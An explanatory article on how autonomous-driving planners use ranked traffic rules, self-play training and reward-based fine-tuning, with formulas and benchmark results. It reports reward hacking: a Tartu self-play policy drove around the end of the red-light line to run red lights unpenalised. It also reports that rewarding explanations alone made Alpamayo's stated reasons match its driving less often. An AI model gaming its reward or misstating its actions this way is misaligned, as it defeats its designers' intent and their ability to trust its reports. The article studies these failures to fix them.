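Gradient descent improves a plan or a network by calculating how a small change would affect its score. If a ranking counts only whether a plan obeys each rule, a small change usually has no effect, so the gradient is usually zero and doesn't show how to improve the plan. If the ranking uses degrees of violation instead, a lower rule matters only when two plans tie exactly on every higher rule, which is rare with continuous quantities.

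The direct workaround is to optimise in stages. The planner finds the best achievable score on the top rule, holds it there, then improves its score on the next. But with N rules there are 2ᴺ combinations of kept and broken rules, and in the worst case the planner might have to solve a problem for each, which means 128 problems for seven rules.

Signal temporal logic can give a learner a slope to follow by scoring how far a rule is met or broken. It is a formal language for conditions on quantities that change over time, with operators such as "always" and "eventually". As *Stratifying Reinforcement Learning with Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) explains, the condition "distance is at least 2 metres" has a robustness score equal to the distance minus 2. "And" takes the lower of two scores, "or" takes the higher, and "always" takes the lowest score over time. If a car is 3.1, 2.4 and then 1.1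 metres from a person, the rule "always keep at least 2 metres away" scores −0.9, and moving the path away from the person at the closest point raises the score.

Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, combined such scores with steeply scaled weights. Their reward for a ranked list of N rules is

R = Σᵢ [ a^(N−i+1) · step(ρᵢ) + ρᵢ/N ]

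Here ρᵢ is the robustness score of rule i, scaled to lie between −a/2 and a/2, and rule 1 ranks highest. The step function is 1 if the plan follows the rule and 0 if not, and a must be greater than 2. With three rules and a = 2.01, following them earns 8.12, 4.04 and 2.01 points. The lower two together earn 6.05, and the second term, which averages the robustness scores, can differ between two plans by at most 2.01. These total 8.06, so a plan that follows the top rule always scores higher than one that breaks it. The formula is still a sum, but progress cannot outweigh safety because following a rule earns a fixed number of points, however well the plan satisfies it.

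To make the reward differentiable, Veer and colleagues replaced each step with a steep S-shaped curve that is almost flat except near the threshold. At their setting, when a plan misses the top rule by 0.5, the slope from that rule's curve is less than a thousandth of the slope from the averaging term, which treats all rules equally. Gradient descent alone could then push the plan in a direction that ignores the ranking.

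Their planner avoids much of this problem by first scoring 7,776 rough manoeuvres and then refining only the best one with ten gradient steps. This takes about a tenth of a second. In simulation, a car going too fast to stop behind a stationary vehicle moved into the next lane if there was a gap, and onto the shoulder if there wasn't. A slower car stopped. The planner produced all three responses with the same settings, although it was given the other vehicles' movements in advance.

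Work on such planners continues. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) relaxes rules in tiers, and *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) combines a strict ranking of the rules with temporal logic.

### Rankings inside learned planners

A car that learns by imitating human drivers can use a ranking of rules to guide it where the recordings of their driving offer little help. *RuleFuser* (Patrikar, Veer and colleagues, 2024) gave each candidate path a number of imaginary votes based on a ranking of seven rules. A network trained on human driving then added votes according to how much evidence the recordings supplied.

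For example, the rules might give 80 votes to waiting and 20 to overtaking. In a familiar scene, the network might add 200 votes for waiting and 800 for overtaking, so overtaking wins by 820 to 280. In an unfamiliar scene, it might add only 2 and 8, so waiting wins by 82 to 28. Combining the rules with imitation improved safety measures in unfamiliar scenes by an average of 38 per cent over imitation alone. But the network has to detect that a scene is unfamiliar, and in familiar scenes the habits it learned from human drivers can override even the top rule.

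Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, built the ranking into reinforcement learning. They ranked safety (no collisions or road departures) first, followed by risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort. The network estimates future reward separately for each objective. At each level, the algorithm discards actions that are clearly worse than another and passes the rest to the next level. It uses only the surviving actions when it updates its estimates, so the policy does not learn to value progress that depends on a collision.

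"Clearly worse" means worse by more than a set tolerance. Without that tolerance, a tiny gain in clearance would outrank any amount of progress, and the car might never move. The estimates are also noisy, so a strict ranking would often act on differences that do not exist.

The team tested the method in CARLA at junctions without traffic lights, against an ordinary learner trained on a weighted sum of the same rewards. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

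| Traffic density | Collisions, weighted sum → ranked | Reached the goal, weighted sum → ranked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24.8% → 17.5% | 73.7% → 81.6% |
| 0.75 | 47.2% → 31.4% | 51.3% → 67.9% |
| 1.0 | 53.8% → 35.3% | 43.4% → 63.7% |

Halving the tolerance accounted for much of the improvement. In the densest traffic it raised the success rate from 45.5 to 63.7 per cent. The benefit of using the ranking during training is less clear. A version that applied the ranking only when choosing actions collided less often at every density (13.6, 27.7 and 33.5 per cent), though it left the road more often. With both kinds of failure combined, that version still did slightly better on the top-ranked objective, but by margins small enough to be chance. Neither version was safe, since both still crashed in at least one drive in eight.

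Other recent systems use rules without ranking them. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) describes a reward that averages the scores of the rules that apply in a scene, adds a small bonus for the share of them satisfied, and subtracts a penalty for departing from expert driving. *DriveSafer* (2026) adds weighted losses for leaving the road, coming too close to others and jerky movement. Some driving benchmarks come closer to a ranking by setting the whole score to zero after a collision.

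### When a small breach should not decide

A strict order lets a trivial breach of a high-ranked rule outweigh a serious breach of a lower one. Helou, Dusi and colleagues at Motional (2021) found in *The Reasonable Crowd* that people disagree with this. They showed 65 experienced drivers pairs of simulated drives and asked which was more reasonable. In one pair, the car strayed slightly on to the wrong side of the road in one drive and passed much too close to a vehicle on its right in the other. The rulebook ranked staying on the correct side above keeping a safe distance, so it favoured the close pass. All 14 people who judged the pair chose the drive in which the car strayed.

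Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring breaches below a threshold learned from such judgements. This would have settled that case, but a breach just above the threshold would again outweigh every lower-ranked rule.

Over the whole set, the 14-rule rulebook matched the crowd's judgement on 78.9 per cent of the pairs it could rank. The median participant agreed with the crowd on 84.1 per cent. A random forest, a standard machine-learning model, reached 82.3 per cent when trained on the same kind of judgements. But in one pair the random forest ranked hitting a pedestrian as better than hitting a vehicle, an error that the order of the rules in the rulebook prevents.

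Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, expanded the list to 19 rules in seven groups and reached 80.9 per cent agreement with people's judgements. Ordering the groups separately for each scenario raised agreement to 86 per cent, though they appear to have fitted those orders to the same judgements. In one scenario, several pedestrians walked close to the car. The default order made the car swerve to restore the required clearance, but most people wanted it to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the breach.

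A rule's wording matters as well as its rank. When Chang and colleagues checked whether the car's centre, rather than its whole body, was on the correct side of the road, the preferred drive changed in 69 pairs.

### Who sets the order

With 19 rules there are more than 10³⁵ possible orders, so nobody can compare them all. NuTonomy's production rulebook had about 15 rules in 2019. Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, including "do not scare farm animals", arranged in about a dozen ranked groups.

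They argued that national or global regulation, set after public debate, should decide the priorities that concern safety and liability, rather than engineers, while manufacturers could decide the rest. Aptiv promoted ranked rules partly because developers could adapt them to each country without rewriting or retraining the decision software. This works for a planner that applies the ranking as it drives, but a policy that learned the ranking through its reward would need more training. Conditions can also call for a different order within the same country. Chang and colleagues give the examples of an ambulance on duty, which may put progress above keeping to the correct side of the road, and a car with weak brakes, which needs to give clearance a higher priority.

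An experiment by Censi and colleagues shows how changing one priority can change which vehicle a car hits. They presented nuTonomy's planner with two simulated vehicles that suddenly appeared 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, when the car was travelling at 9.5 metres a second and could not stop in time. When all collisions ranked equally, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to brake. When avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault took priority, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving against the traffic. That crash happened at a higher speed, but it spared the people in the other lane, who had done nothing wrong.

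## Learning to drive by self-play, without human examples

A policy that learns to drive by trial and error needs other road users to train among. Waymo's BC-SAC trained among recorded cars that could not react to it, and other policies have trained among cars that follow a simple formula. In self-play, the other road users are copies of the policy itself, so the traffic improves as the policy does. Researchers had already used self-play for board games and video games. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple, 2025) describes a driving policy trained this way without any examples of human driving.

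### One network drives everyone

Apple's simulator, Gigaflow, runs 38,400 worlds at once on eight graphics processors, with up to 150 road users in each. A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days. The team estimates a cost of less than $5 per million kilometres, which puts the full run at under $8,000.

Gigaflow has no cameras, which helps make it fast. The policy receives the positions and speeds of the 20 nearest road users, along with the lanes, road edges and traffic lights around it. Road users start at random places on distorted versions of eight synthetic maps and try to reach random destinations, without any scripted scenarios.

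A single network controls every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian. To make them behave differently, Gigaflow gives each one its own size, handling and reward weights, drawn at random at the start of each episode. The network receives the reward weights of the road user it is controlling as an input, but not anyone else's. This technique is called reward conditioning. In the table, α is the weight of each term.

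| Term | Points | Range of α |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | +1 for reaching a waypoint or the destination | None, but the required closeness varies from 2 to 12 m |
| Collision | −(α + 0.1 × speed in m/s) | 0 to 3 |
| Leaving the road | −α | 0 to 3 |
| Red light | −α for crossing the stop line on red | 0 to 1 |
| Comfort | −α for each limit on acceleration or jerk that the car exceeds | 0 to 0.1 |
| Lane direction | Penalty for facing against traffic, with an extra part that grows with speed, and a tiny bonus for pointing along the lane | 0.00025 to 0.025 per second; the speed part has its own weight, 0 to 1 |
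| Lane centre | Penalty for distance from a preferred position, up to 0.5 m either side of the centre | 0.00025 to 0.0075 per second |
| Reversing | −α | 0.00025 to 0.0075 per second |
| Forward motion | +α above 2.5 m/s | Fixed at 0.0025 per second |
| Time | −α while moving | Fixed at 0.000025 per second |

After training, engineers can change how the policy drives by setting the weights. For its safety test, the Apple team set the collision and off-road weights to 3 and the red-light weight to 1, the maximum for each. The same network can therefore train in chaotic traffic and drive carefully afterwards. However, a wrong setting can also make it drive worse without any change to the network. For example, lowering the red-light weight makes the policy more likely to run red lights.

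The red-light penalty works only because the simulated lights change quickly. Gigaflow discounts future reward by a factor of 0.999 for every 0.3 seconds. If a car's remaining reward is worth 4 points, waiting ten seconds loses about 0.13 points, much less than the 1-point penalty for running the light. Waiting 90 seconds would lose 1.04 points, so the car would do better to run the light. The team therefore capped simulated red lights at ten seconds. The policy still waited at the longer lights in the benchmarks. The team attributed this to the policy's reactive nature, as the network has no memory of how long it has been waiting.

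### How a crash penalty can produce caution

The reward has no term for giving way, keeping a distance or merging politely. To see how such behaviour can arise anyway, suppose two cars approach a gap that is wide enough for one. Going first gains a car g points by saving time, and a crash costs it C points. If the other car goes with probability p, going is better than waiting when (1 − p)·g is greater than p·C, which means when

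p < g/(g + C)

If g is 0.1 and the speed is 10 metres a second, a collision weight of 3 means that a crash deducts 4 points, so the car should go only if the chance that the other car also goes is below 2.4 per cent. With a collision weight of 0, a crash deducts 1 point and the limit is 9 per cent.

Since a car cannot see the other car's weights, it has to judge p from how the other car moves. If the other car slows, p falls. A car can also influence the other's judgement by slowing early or edging forward, which is a simple form of negotiation. The population includes reckless drivers, so a policy that assumes everyone will give way crashes often and loses points.

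The Apple team made the traffic even less predictable. Up to 5 per cent of road users occasionally could not see other vehicles, and up to 10 per cent braked sharply at random moments. Other drivers could not identify these road users in advance, so their only protection was to leave room for everyone.

These skills took a lot of practice. In one test, an obstruction forced several motorway lanes to merge into one. Early in training, cars starting in the far lane usually failed or merged unreliably. All of them got through only after about 90 million kilometres of driving.

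The penalties are small by the standards of Knox and colleagues' risk-tolerance check, since even the most careful driver can offset the penalty for a crash at 10 metres a second by reaching four waypoints. They are enough to discourage crashes in Gigaflow because a skilled driver there can avoid nearly all of them with little delay, which isn't always possible on real roads.

Gigaflow's speed also weakens Mobileye's variance argument, at least in simulation. Gigaflow simulates 7.2 million kilometres of driving an hour, so a policy that crashed once in 3 million kilometres would still crash about every 25 minutes. The team also discarded roughly 80 per cent of the training samples and kept those whose outcome was noticeably better or worse than the critic predicted. This concentrates training on rare events, but only on the kinds the simulator can produce.

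### Three million kilometres between incidents

The Apple team tested one policy on three outside benchmarks without training it on any of them. It scored 93.8 out of 100 on nuPlan, compared with 92.2 for the best earlier planner, and 92 on CARLA's Longest6 routes, compared with 83. In Waymax, a simulator built on Waymo's recordings, it collided in 0.43 per cent of scenarios, while an imitation policy had collided in 4.59 per cent.

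Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed all 187 Waymax collisions and judged that their policy could have avoided only five. In most of the others, a simulated car drove into the policy's car, or the policy's car was already in a collision when the scenario began, typically with a pedestrian. The team made these judgements itself, but it published videos of the incidents.

In a separate test in Gigaflow itself, the policy averaged more than 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents (collisions or road departures). That is more than three times the distance Americans drive per police-reported crash. But the result doesn't predict how often the policy would crash among people, because every car in the test ran the same policy with the careful settings. The team had also removed the random disturbances to the cars' handling and made each car treat itself as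 10 centimetres wider on every side.

### What emerged in Tartu

Researchers at the University of Tartu want to use self-play to train a car for their city in Estonia. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies on a detailed map of Tartu with a reward modelled on Gigaflow's. Their networks had about 600,000 parameters, a tenth of Gigaflow's total, and the better-studied one, a Transformer, trained on 57 years of driving, compared with Gigaflow's 9,500.

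The table compares that policy with Gigaflow's on three sets of CARLA routes, with Tartu's figure first in each cell. The driving score runs from 0 to 100, and the other columns are rates per kilometre.

| Routes | Driving score | Collisions with vehicles | Red-light violations | Stop-sign violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard | 29 / 93 | 0.02 / 0.07 | 2.20 / 0.01 | 0.73 / 0.00 |
| LAV | 17 / 99 | 0.04 / 0.00 | 3.66 / 0.00 | 2.13 / 0.00 |
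| Longest6 | 23 / 92 | 0.10 / 0.08 | 2.82 / 0.04 | 0.64 / 0.03 |

The Tartu policy hit other vehicles about as rarely as Gigaflow's did, despite its much smaller network and shorter training. It scored far worse mainly because it broke traffic rules and did not always finish the route. On Waymax, however, its collision rate was about five times Gigaflow's, at 2.20 per cent against 0.43 per cent.

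Reward conditioning worked as intended. In the last part of training, cars with a collision weight below 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, were involved in 49 per cent of collisions, although only 19 per cent of pairs would include such a car if weights were spread evenly. The other car's weight made little difference, so a high weight gave a car limited protection against one with a low weight.

Sisask and colleagues then built scenarios on the Tartu map to see which rules the policy had learned.

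| Situation | What the policy did |
|---|---|
| Must turn but starts in the wrong lane (128 scenarios) | Changed lane before turning in all but one, though only 1 to 3 seconds before left turns |
| Two cars on course to collide, one on a side road with a give-way line (63) | Never collided; the car on the main road gave way in 59% |
| Pedestrian waiting at a crosswalk (64) | Stopped in 39% |
| Pedestrian walking across (64) | Stopped in 14%, passed behind the pedestrian in 71% and drove across in front in 15% |

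The third and fourth rows suggest that the policy had learned to avoid hitting pedestrians but not to give them priority. Passing behind someone who is still on the crosswalk causes no collision in a simulator where pedestrians follow fixed paths, but a real pedestrian might stop or turn back.

### Around the end of the stop line

The researchers watched recordings of 110 red-light violations in CARLA and found that about 84 per cent came from a difference in how the two simulators define a violation. The Tartu simulator penalised a car for touching the stop line while the light was red, whereas CARLA also counts a violation if the light changes after the car has crossed the line but before it is fully inside the junction.

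The remaining 16 per cent were cases of reward hacking. In the simulator, a traffic light is a coloured line across the lane into the junction. The line doesn't extend across the oncoming lane, so the policy learned to swerve into that lane, drive round the end of the line and enter the junction on red without a penalty. The designers wanted the car to stay out of the junction on red, but they penalised only crossing the line.

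Gigaflow modelled traffic lights similarly, yet its policy almost never ran a red light, and Sisask and colleagues could not explain why. The difference doesn't seem to come from a weaker penalty for driving on the wrong side in the Tartu simulator. At 10 metres a second and the strictest settings, a car facing oncoming traffic loses about 0.28 points a second in Gigaflow and 0.25 in the Tartu simulator. The Tartu simulator also gives only a quarter as many points as Gigaflow for reaching a waypoint. The Tartu team suggests adding a penalty for driving through the junction while the light is red, whichever lane the car uses to get there.

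### Rules that copies do not need

The reward had no term for stop signs, so the policy could ignore them without exploiting a loophole. The Tartu map marks stop signs and give-way signs with the same kind of line. Because give-way signs are far more common in the city, the researchers treated every line as a give-way line and did not penalise crossing it.

In 62 per cent of the 117 stop-sign violations reviewed in CARLA, no other vehicle was at the junction or the policy had no need to interact with one. In 24 per cent, the policy stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the other 14 per cent, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. The policy was therefore mostly responding to traffic and ignoring the sign. Because the Tartu simulator assumed perfect perception, the policy had nothing to gain from a full stop at an empty junction, as with Tesla's rolling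 stops.

Gigaflow's much lower rate of stop-sign violations doesn't show whether more training would teach the rule, because it's unclear whether Gigaflow was penalized for running stop signs. The main text of the Apple paper lists this penalty, but the detailed formula in its appendix covers only red lights.

The give-way test shows the problem more clearly. When the researchers hid the give-way lines from the policy and repeated the 63 scenarios, the outcome changed in only one. The copies of the policy had some way of settling who went first, but there was no sign that it involved the lines.

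This follows from the reward. Whether the car on the side road or the one on the main road waits, that car loses a little time and nobody crashes. Both customs earn the same total reward, so training doesn't favour the one in the traffic code, and longer training alone wouldn't change that. By contrast, the reward penalises driving against the direction of a lane, so a policy can learn which side of the road to use.

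Self-play finds behaviour that scores well when a driving policy meets copies of itself. If several conventions avoid collisions equally well, it may settle on any of them. The Tartu copies shared a convention and never collided in the give-way test, but a human driver on the main road expects the other car to wait.

### Copies and people

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) write in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that a key limitation of pure self-play is that it can produce "effective but alien driving conventions incompatible with people". A policy trained this way may respond wrongly to a person's hesitation, or rely on cooperation that a person doesn't give. In CARLA, the Tartu policy sometimes pulled out to pass the car in front while another vehicle was approaching. Both vehicles braked in time, but then neither made room and the policy's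 car stayed stuck.

Gigaflow's benchmark results are weaker evidence against this objection than they first appear. In the tests that the Apple paper describes as taking place among human drivers, only the starting positions, and in Waymax the routes, came from recordings of people. In nuPlan and Waymax, a standard car-following formula that doesn't model offense, confusion or impatience controlled the other cars' speeds.

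The Apple team also measured realism directly with the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. A policy continues a recorded scene 32 times, and its score, from 0 to 1, reflects how likely the real continuation is, judging by the simulated ones. Gigaflow scored 0.62, compared with 0.50 for a stationary policy and 0.72 for the recorded human driving, so the meaningful range is narrow.

### Anchoring to a model of human driving

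One remedy is to keep self-play but penalise the policy for driving unlike people. Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACER*, first trained a reference model on recorded traffic to predict how likely a person is to make each of 200 short movements. During self-play, their method subtracts a penalty from the training objective:

β · Σₐ π(a | o) · log[ π(a | o) / π_ref(a | s) ]

Here π(a | o) is the probability that the policy chooses movement a given what it observes, o, and π_ref(a | s) is the reference model's probability for the same movement given the whole scene, s. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the policy and the reference model give every movement the same probability. The weight β sets the strength of the penalty.

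Suppose the reference model assigns a 90 per cent probability to waiting at a give-way line and 10 per cent to pulling out. A policy that does each half the time has a divergence of 0.51, and one that always pulls out has a divergence of 2.30. The two customs at the junction no longer score the same, because only one matches human driving.

On Waymo's challenge, this raised the realism score for vehicles from 0.710 with plain self-play to 0.741. The policy's closest attempt at each scene was on average 4.1 metres from the recorded path, compared with 12.7 metres for plain self-play. The score for pedestrians and cyclists rose from 0.648 to 0.729, but fell to 0.607 without the KL penalty. Adding points for each humanlike movement instead had little effect.

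The reference model does not have to be very good. One with a realism score of only 0.64 still produced a policy that scored 0.73, probably because the policy could correct the reference model's faults through practice. But a penalty for departing from human driving also discourages departures that are safer. For example, if people in the recordings roll through stop signs, the penalty discourages full stops.

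The realism score has a similar weakness. In one scene the recorded driver turned into a car park while the policy drove straight on, and the score fell even though driving straight on was legal. Chang and colleagues also note that when sensor noise makes recorded cars appear to collide, a policy can score better by reproducing the collision.

### Training with different kinds of road user

Another approach uses no human driving data and trains a more varied mix of road users. In Gigaflow, a pedestrian moves like a very small car. *SHRED* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists together, each with their own way of moving and their own reward. Pedestrians lose some points for walking in the road but may still do it, so drivers encounter jaywalkers. A car that hits a pedestrian receives twice the usual collision penalty.

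SHRED scored 0.631 for realism on the 2023 version of Waymo's challenge, compared with 0.619 for Gigaflow. A version of SHRED that gave every road user the same rewards and movement scored 0.604. On InterPlan, a benchmark of awkward situations such as jaywalking, roadworks and accident sites, SHRED scored 67.5 out of 100. A version trained with scripted pedestrians and no cyclists scored 54.2. The gap was smaller on a larger set of 335 InterPlan scenarios, where the two scored 70.1 and 66.7.

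*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026), like DriveZero, mixes learned and rule-based traffic. Its simulator includes cautious and assertive cars that follow formulas, parked vehicles, crashed cars, roadworks and people who cross outside crosswalks. The policy can't develop private conventions with these road users, because their behaviour doesn't adapt to its own.

TerraZero scored 94.2 on nuPlan, slightly above Gigaflow's 93.8, and 70.9 on the InterPlan scenarios, above SHRED's 67.5. The table compares TerraZero with plain self-play, SPACeR and the imitation model CAT-K on the 2024 version of Waymo's challenge. A dash means the figure is not available.

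| Method | Human driving data | Realism, vehicles | Realism, pedestrians and cyclists | Vehicle collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | Starting positions and goals | 0.710 | 0.648 | 3.8% |
| SPACeR | Also a reference model | 0.741 | 0.729 | 3.6% |
| TerraZero | None | 0.740 | 0.688 | 0.6% |
| CAT-K | Trained on recordings | 0.766 | – | 6.0% |

For vehicles, a varied population matched the realism of anchoring with far fewer collisions. Anchoring still helped more with pedestrians and cyclists, whose behavior is perhaps harder to learn from a simple reward. Most of the work on SPACeR, SHRED and TerraZero took place at one company, Applied Intuition, and none of the three teams tested its policy with people who could react to it.

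A varied population also does not guarantee that a policy learns who has priority. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that right-of-way conventions may not emerge in SHRED if the reward leaves them out. TerraZero partly addresses this with explicit rules. It penalises crossing a stop line on red and requires a car at a stop sign to stay below a set speed for a certain time before going.

Companies are already using self-play. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), from the truck developer PlusAI, describes it as a way to train for dangerous interactions that are rare on real roads. But engineers still can't express some driving conventions as rules in the reward. Sisask and colleagues have not yet found a general way for software to determine whether a car gave way at a line, because a car that arrives late can follow the same path as one that holds back to let another go first. They suggest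 combining self-play with human data for such cases, as Cornelisse's team does.

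## End-to-end driving models trained on safety scores

Self-play policies learn from exact positions, but a real car has to work from its sensors. An end-to-end network turns camera images directly into a path, which may leave engineers no internal variable to write a rule about. They can still judge the path, though. During training, the software has the positions of everyone in the scene, so it can check whether the path would have hit anybody, turn the result into a score, and adjust the network to score higher.

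### The case for training the whole chain at once

Hawke and colleagues at Wayve argued in *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle* (2021) that the industry's staged designs rested on decade-old decisions, and that a system that learned to drive from data would adapt more easily to new places. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, explained the company's end-to-end approach in an October 2025 post on X, arguing that human values are hard to write as code and easier to learn from data, and that the boundary between perception and planning is hard to define. One of his examples was a car that must either drive through a large puddle or move briefly into the oncoming lane.

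The chipmaker NVIDIA similarly argues in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) that all parts of the network can train towards the same goal when there are no hand-designed interfaces between the stages. The paper also concedes that end-to-end models remain fragile in rare and dangerous situations, where there are few recordings to learn from.

These arguments are mostly about competence. A network that handles the puddle sensibly may still have no limit on how close it passes to a person. Waymo does not rely on such a network without a separate check.

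### Scoring four seconds of driving

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024) defined a widely used driving score in *NAVSIM*. The planner receives sensor data from a recorded scene and outputs a path for the next four seconds. Software then moves the car along that path while all other road users repeat their recorded movements, and calculates

score = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C)/12

NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 0 if it hits a vehicle or a person. DAC is 1 if the car stays on the drivable area and 0 otherwise. EP is the car's progress as a share of the progress a rule-based planner could safely make. TTC is 1 if the car always stays at least about a second from a collision at its current speed and heading. C is 1 if acceleration and jerk stay within comfortable limits.

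A path that makes 90 per cent of the possible progress and is perfect otherwise scores (4.5 + 5 + 2)/12 = 0.96. If the same path hits a cyclist, NC is 0, which makes the whole score 0.

Within one scene, no amount of progress can make up for hitting the cyclist. But training maximises the average score over many scenes, so progress in some scenes can make up for collisions in others. A car that stands still where it could have driven has an EP of 0 and scores 7/12, or 0.58, if nothing else goes wrong. A car that makes full progress scores 1 when it doesn't crash. By Knox and colleagues' risk-tolerance check, driving therefore gives a higher average score than standing still as long as the chance of a collision within four seconds of driving is below 42 per cent. Raising progress from 80 to 90 per cent also improves the average score, even if it adds a 4 per cent chance of a collision.

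### Comparing paths within a group

A network trained only on human driving already produces plausible paths, and can produce several different ones for the same scene. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek developed for language models, uses that variety. One round of training has four steps:

1. The network samples several paths for one scene.
2. The reward function scores each path.
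3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score. The result is the path's advantage, A.
4. Training makes paths with a high advantage more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original network.

In step 4, *Alpamayo-R1* gives each path i the weight exp(β·Aᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(β·Aⱼ), where a larger β shifts more of the weight to the best paths. The table shows this calculation for a group of four paths with β = 2, the last of which ends in a collision.

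| Path | Score | Advantage | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 38% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 31% |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 25% |
| 4 | 0 | −0.6 | 6% |

These weights shift the network towards paths 1 and 2 and away from path 4. Equal weights of 25 per cent would, on average, leave it unchanged.

GRPO uses the group's average score where SAC uses a critic, so a path that handles a hard scene better than the others isn't penalised for the scene's difficulty. But the network can learn only from differences within a group. If it collides in 1 per cent of its sampled paths, only about 8 per cent of groups of eight contain a collision. At 0.1 per cent, fewer than 1 per cent of groups do, and the network learns about progress and comfort from the rest. Mobileye's objection to learning from rare crashes applies here too, although engineers can reduce the problem by choosing difficult scenes.

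### Training on safer and less safe pairs

Preference training uses even less of the score. The network samples two paths for a scene, and a person or a safety check decides which is better. In direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced for language models in 2023, training then minimises

−log σ( β·[ log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − log(π(b)/π₀(b)) ] )

Here a is the preferred path, b is the rejected path, π is the probability the network now gives a path, π₀ is the probability it gave that path before, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The loss falls when a gains probability relative to b.

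Suppose the safe path starts with a probability of 10 per cent and the colliding path with 20 per cent. The difference in the square brackets is 1.39 if training swaps the two figures, and also 1.39 if the safe path falls to 8 per cent and the colliding path to 4. The loss is the same, but in the second case 18 per cent of the total probability has moved to paths that nobody compared, some of which may be worse. The label on a pair also shows only which path is safer, so a collision that scratches a bumper can get the same label as one that kills a pedestrian. Safety checks can at least produce these labels in bulk without anyone watching the drives.

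Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Risk Fields for Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, compare places on the road instead of whole paths. They reason that nobody can measure the true risk of a spot in front of a car, but it is often clear which of two spots is riskier. Their system, DRiF, learns to produce a risk map of the surroundings along with a planned path. For each training image, software samples 300 points and sorts the dangerous ones into three classes. The riskiest are points that the car and another road user would reach at the same time, then points they would reach at different times, then points that another road user will occupy. A rule-based score ranks the points within each class.

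If point i is riskier than point j, the loss is

max(0, γ − (rᵢ − rⱼ))

where r is the predicted risk and γ a margin. With γ = 1 and predictions of 0.3 for the riskier point and 0.5 for the other, the loss is 1.2. It reaches zero once the riskier point scores at least 1 higher. The planner doesn't consult the map when it drives, but it shares most of its network with the part that draws it.

The team tested DRiF on the 220 simulated routes of Bench2Drive, against a strong planner called TF++.

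| Planner | Input | Driving score | Success rate | Routes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF++ | One frame | 84.4 | 69.1% | 20.5% |
| DRiF | One frame | 85.2 | 67.3% | 25.5% |
| TF++ | Four frames | 85.7 | 69.1% | 22.7% |
| DRiF | Four frames | 88.8 | 75.9% | 15.9% |

With four frames, DRiF had collisions on 35 routes and TF++ on 50. With one frame, DRiF had collisions on 56 routes and TF++ on 45, perhaps because DRiF's labels depend on where others are heading, and a single frame shows little of that. Training on the risk scores themselves instead of their order gave a driving score of 85.4, slightly below TF++. This supports using relative labels, though the order still comes from hand-written rules. DRiF and TF++ both scored 50 out of 100 on giving way, compared with 90 for the expert they had learned from. Tian and colleagues say their labels cover only a few kinds of risk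 so far.

### Alpamayo: a driver that explains itself

NVIDIA's Alpamayo models write a short explanation, for example that the car is moving right to avoid construction barriers, and then output a path for about six seconds. NVIDIA trained the version in *Alpamayo-R1* in three stages. In the first, the model learned to predict paths from a collection of 80,000 hours of driving in 25 countries. In the second, it learned to give reasons from 700,000 video segments with written explanations. People wrote or checked roughly a tenth of these explanations and were told to discard any clip with illegal or unsafe driving. Other AI models labelled the rest.

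In the third stage, NVIDIA tuned the network with GRPO. The reward has three parts. A large language model compares the explanation with a reference and gives it up to 5 points. A consistency check gives 1 point if the path does what the explanation says and 0 if it doesn't, so a network that writes "slow down" and accelerates gets nothing. The third part judges the path itself:

r = λ₁·‖x − x_human‖² + λ₂·[collision] + λ₃·J(x)

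The first term measures the distance from the human driver's path, the second is 1 if the path hits anything, and J measures jerk. The weights λ must be negative for these terms to act as penalties. The collision term does not depend on the vehicle's speed, as in many of the rewards that Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed.

NVIDIA added the parts one at a time to a small version of the model with half a billion parameters.

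| Training | Distance from human path | Explanation (0–5) | Path matches explanation | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 62% | 6.9% |
| + explanation reward | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 53% | 5.8% |
| + consistency reward | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 85% | 6.2% |
| + safety reward | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 83% | 3.7% |

The second row shows that a car's explanations can be an unreliable check on its driving. When NVIDIA rewarded only the explanations, their scores rose but the driving matched them less often. The consistency reward fixed this, but an explanation can match the driving and still be wrong, as when a car overlooks a cyclist and both its explanation and its driving are to keep going.

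Most of the fall in close encounters came from the reward that penalised collisions directly. Adding it cut the rate of close encounters by 40 per cent, with almost no loss on the other measures. However, these figures come from an open-loop test.

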